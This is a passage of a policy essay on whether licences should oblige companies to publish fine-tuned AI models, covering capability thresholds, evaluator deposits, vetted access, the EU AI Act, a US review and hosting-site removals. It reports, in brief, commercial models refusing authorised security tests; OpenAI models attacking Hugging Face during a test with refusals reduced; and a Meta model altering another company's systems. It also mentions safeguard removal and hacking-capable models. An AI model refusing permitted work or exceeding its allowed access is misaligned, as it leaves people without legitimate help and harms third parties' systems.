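| Full publication duty | Every modified model the licence covers | None after release | Exposes specialist models |
| Duty with a capability exemption | Models below the threshold | Makers can keep the most capable models private | A poor test exempts the wrong models |
| Documentation only | Descriptions of the model and its data | Makers keep the weights | Outsiders can't run the model or check the descriptions |
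| Deposit with an evaluator | Test results, if the evaluator publishes them | The maker and the evaluator hold the weights | The public has to trust the evaluator, and thieves have a new target |
| Delayed release | Everything, after the delay | Full control until then | Control ends for good, perhaps too soon |
| Vetted access | Use of the model, for approved people | The maker can remove a user | Small defenders get left out |
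| No duty | Whatever makers choose to share | Makers decide everything | Companies can take open work and give nothing back |

### Exempting dangerous models

A licence could require companies to publish modified models unless the models score above a set level on tests of dangerous abilities. The retailer would publish its customer-service model, and the security company would keep its hacking model private. This wouldn't need an entirely new licence, because version 3 of the GPL and the AGPL let copyright holders add exceptions.

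The choice of test could decide which models must be published. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives results from Z.ai's own testing. On CyberGym, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, so almost any threshold would put them on the same side. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%, so a rule that exempted models scoring above 60% would require publication of a model like GLM-5.3 but not one like Mythos 5.

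A company might also cross the threshold by accident, so it would have to test every version to know whether it had to publish. Z.ai, for example, more than doubled GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score of 24.4% without setting out to.

Developers usually want their models to look safe, but under the exemption, a company that wanted to keep its work secret would benefit from a high danger score. Someone independent would therefore have to run the tests.

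The threshold could be fixed, or it could move with the best model that anyone can download. With a moving threshold, the security company's exemption might last four to seven months, based on UK AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cybersecurity. Publishing the company's model after that would add little to what people could already download. But the threshold would rise with the open models however dangerous they became, so it would also need a fixed ceiling.

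No threshold of this kind would cover the image model trained on one woman's photographs, because that model isn't especially capable. A licence would need a separate exception for models of real people.

### Documents in place of weights

Another rule would require publishing a description of the modified model, its training and its data, but not its weights. The security company could disclose that it had trained its model on incident reports from power stations without handing over the reports or the model. Customers could use the descriptions to compare products, and copyright owners could check them for signs that a company had used their work.

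However, nobody outside the company could confirm the description, and the original model's developers would get no improved version in return. The level of detail is also hard to set, because a summary precise enough to be useful could also serve as a reading list for somebody who wants to restore knowledge that a developer filtered out.

### Depositing the model with an evaluator

The company could instead deposit its weights with a body such as CAISI or UK AISI, which would test them and publish the results. Governments already do some of this testing without a permanent deposit. In July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3 on 41 ExploitBench tasks. The model never achieved the most severe outcome, which is running code of its choice on the target. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 tasks.

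If the company had to deposit the weights permanently, the evaluator could repeat its tests as methods improved and release the weights later, for instance when the company's exemption lapsed. But a store of specialist hacking models would attract thieves, and outsiders would get a report instead of a model they could use or change.

### Delays and vetted access

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's 753 billion weights for about two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model. During that time, Z.ai released a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, with 320 billion weights, under the MIT licence.

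Two weeks is long enough to find some flaws and repair a few of them. But it's short compared with the gap of four to seven months between open and closed models, and many hospitals and small firms take more than two weeks to install an update. A copyleft licence could let the security company wait six months before offering its weights, which would preserve most of the defenders' head start. Delay helps much less with biological threats, because there is no patch to install.

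OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of exploiting security flaws, and this kind of vetted access has no end date.

*Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that commercial providers regularly refuse to help with authorised security tests, even when the tester has a contract and written permission. It adds that some evidence can't leave the client's premises, which rules out a hosted model. The firm prefers tiered access with real accountability to a choice between unrestricted private models and hosted ones that a provider can weaken without notice.

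Keeping the weights private doesn't protect against the company that holds them, either. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI had reduced their refusals for a test. Mishcon de Reya says it took around ten days to identify the problem.

A licence with a network-use clause would need an explicit exception for vetted access, because approved clients could otherwise claim the weights.

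### Responsible-use licences

OpenRAIL licences let anyone use, modify and share a released model, but forbid a list of specific uses. Mitchell's *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* examines the version that the research collaboration BigScience and the Responsible AI group wrote for models.

Anyone who distributes the model or a modified version must include the restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in their own agreement with users and require those users to comply. If a company fine-tunes a BigScience model, its customers should therefore face the same restrictions. But the company doesn't have to publish its version.

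OpenRAIL's list of forbidden uses conflicts with the Open Source Initiative's definitions, which require freedom to use the work for any purpose. It also conflicts with copyleft licences such as the AGPL. If someone merges an OpenRAIL model with an AGPL model, OpenRAIL requires the merged model to carry its use restrictions, while the AGPL forbids any restrictions beyond its own. If both licences bind, the person can't distribute the merged model without breaking one of them.

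Enforcement is the more practical problem. Mitchell, a lawyer, can't tell from the text who is supposed to enforce the restrictions. If somebody used the fine-tuned model to harass a person online, it is unclear whether the victim or BigScience could sue, or whether the company in the middle would have to. As of late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court over such rules. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbade.

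Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) describes developers' usage rules as part of a longer tradition that includes policies for websites and public computers, which are also enforced unevenly. Even so, Mitchell thinks a credible legal threat can deter people who are easy to find. He suggests that a stronger licence could require companies to enforce the restrictions and report suspected breaches, and let the people harmed bring claims. Such a licence might help the woman in the photographs, but it would do little if she couldn't identify the man who trained the model.

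### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act rewards developers for publishing weights but does not require them to. Companies that offer general-purpose models must normally prepare technical documentation for regulators and information for businesses that build on the model. Open-source releases can be exempt from both duties, but the licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer must publish the weights along with information about the architecture and how to use the model.

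Under the EU AI Act's open-source exemption, developers can keep their training code and full dataset private, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Act's preamble allows exempt models to use copyleft licences, which require later versions to keep the same terms.

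Someone who modifies a model can legally become its provider. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 suggest this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For gpt-oss-120b, that would be about 700,000 processor-hours, or $1.4 million at the earlier illustrative price of $2 an hour, whereas removing a model's refusals can take minutes.

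A person who removes a model's refusals therefore falls far below the threshold, as would most companies that fine-tune a model for their own business. The rule sensibly spares small firms paperwork, but the amount of computing used is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. Even a company above the threshold would mainly have to document its changes, and it could keep the modified weights private.

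*Beyond the Binary* explains that the Act's voluntary code of practice encourages safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to later users.

### The American review

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets the government get access to certain models in the 30 days before their release. On 4 August the White House showed AI companies a framework for testing such models. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the framework covers only closed American models with the most advanced cybersecurity abilities, and developers can choose whether to submit them. Open-weight models might face review later if their abilities improve sharply.

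The details are uncertain because the administration had not published the framework by mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted at the time that it was still unclear which models the framework covered. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) says the exemption is for American companies' open-weight models, while *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) says it seems to cover Chinese ones too.

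If the reports are right, the government wants to see hosted models first. That is the wrong order, because a provider that finds a problem in a hosted model can add a filter or withdraw the model. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, gives the example of Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which altered another company's systems during a security test after an outside tester misconfigured it. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason why publication should exempt that version from the same testing.

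The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, urged lawmakers in early December to protect access to open models, citing lower costs among the benefits (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

Neither the EU Act nor the American review, as reported, requires anyone to publish modified weights. Giving officials early access to a model does not make it public. For now, if a company has to publish its modified model, the requirement almost certainly comes from a licence.

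### Mandatory testing and tiered release

Anthropic wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, but would exempt smaller developers. Mishcon de Reya considers this the right structure because large companies can afford testing far more easily than a small open-source team can. It adds that AI companies shouldn't set the thresholds alone.

If the exemption for small developers were based on company size, though, it could exempt some very capable models. The security company might have twenty employees and still produce one of the most capable hacking models in the world by fine-tuning somebody else's.

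MacCarthy would go further and ban models that fail. He considers the objection that people can share published weights around the world within minutes and only honest companies would obey a ban. He replies that countries ban guns and child abuse images despite the same problem, and that most people get models through sites such as Hugging Face or run them on rented servers, both of which American law can reach. For companies outside its reach, he wants cooperation with China.

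This argument is fairly persuasive for very large models, which need expensive hardware, but much less so for a model that fits on a laptop, because one download is enough to run and copy it. Banning a model before its first release would work better than trying to remove copies afterwards.

He is less convincing when he answers the objection that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because people can remove them. He says people can also fine-tune the safeguards out of closed models, but a closed model's provider can supervise that fine-tuning. A better answer is to test the model with its refusals weakened, as UK AISI recommends.

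*Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of release, with more openness for models whose developers can show that the risks are under control. One reason is that "open-weight" covers very different models. Among the ten most downloaded text models in July 2025, some were about 400 times larger than others. Companies also had no common standard, so one could freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

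A publication duty with tiers could combine several of the designs above. Makers might publish most modified models immediately, publish the more capable ones after a delay, and offer the most dangerous only to vetted users. There are too many fine-tuned versions to test each one carefully, so a modified model would probably have to keep the original's tier unless its maker had trained it on a listed subject such as virology or hacking. The retailer could then publish without a review, while the vaccine maker and the security company would have to request one.

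### What hosting sites remove

Hosting sites already decide which modified models are easy to find. Hugging Face's policy, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Platform Abuse and Security Violations*, bans content designed to "gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code. Uploaders must also take steps to reduce the risk that people will use their models to make child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. The site can remove files and suspend accounts.

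A model without refusals doesn't clearly break these rules. It may help with malware, but its maker may have designed it for novelists. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) explains that models are harder to moderate than pictures or posts because they are also tools, which people can use in ways that neither the maker nor the site expects. Hugging Face had no content policy in 2022, when a researcher uploaded a model trained on posts from a notoriously hateful forum. The chief executive first suggested keeping the model online with warnings and without the one-click demonstration. Staff later blocked all access to it.

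Hugging Face's decisions in 2026 look no more consistent. More than a month after the company removed the version of GLM-5.3 advertised for hacking, Stokel-Walker found that the same maker still had another unrestricted GLM-5.3 on the site, which users could download after accepting some conditions. Stokel-Walker also found other people's models advertised for attacks still on the site. The company didn't explain why it treated them differently. It may have based the removal more on how the model was advertised than on what it could do, in which case a maker could avoid removal by choosing a less provocative name.

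Image models show a similar pattern. A European watchdog found that seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman when plainly asked, and that only 3% had any moderation (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*).

Removing a model from one site can also just move it to another. Civitai, a site for image models, banned models of real people after payment companies put pressure on it. Users had organised to save the models, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that they reuploaded them to Hugging Face. Removal still makes a model harder for beginners to find.

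A host's rules wouldn't exempt a company from a duty to publish. If Hugging Face took down the security company's model, clients entitled to the weights could still demand them, and the company would have to provide them another way.

Nvidia agreed in September to buy Hugging Face, the largest host, for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) promised to keep the site open to models from every developer and to customers who use other companies' chips. He also offered help with safety and model evaluation, but didn't say what Nvidia would do about unrestricted versions. The site hosted about 6,500 of these in July, according to Stokel-Walker. That is about 0.2% of the more than 3 million models on the site.

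Nvidia's Hugging Face deal hasn't closed, and Nvidia expects it to close in the first half of 2027. The US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia’s $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). As a chipmaker, Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep as many models available as it can.
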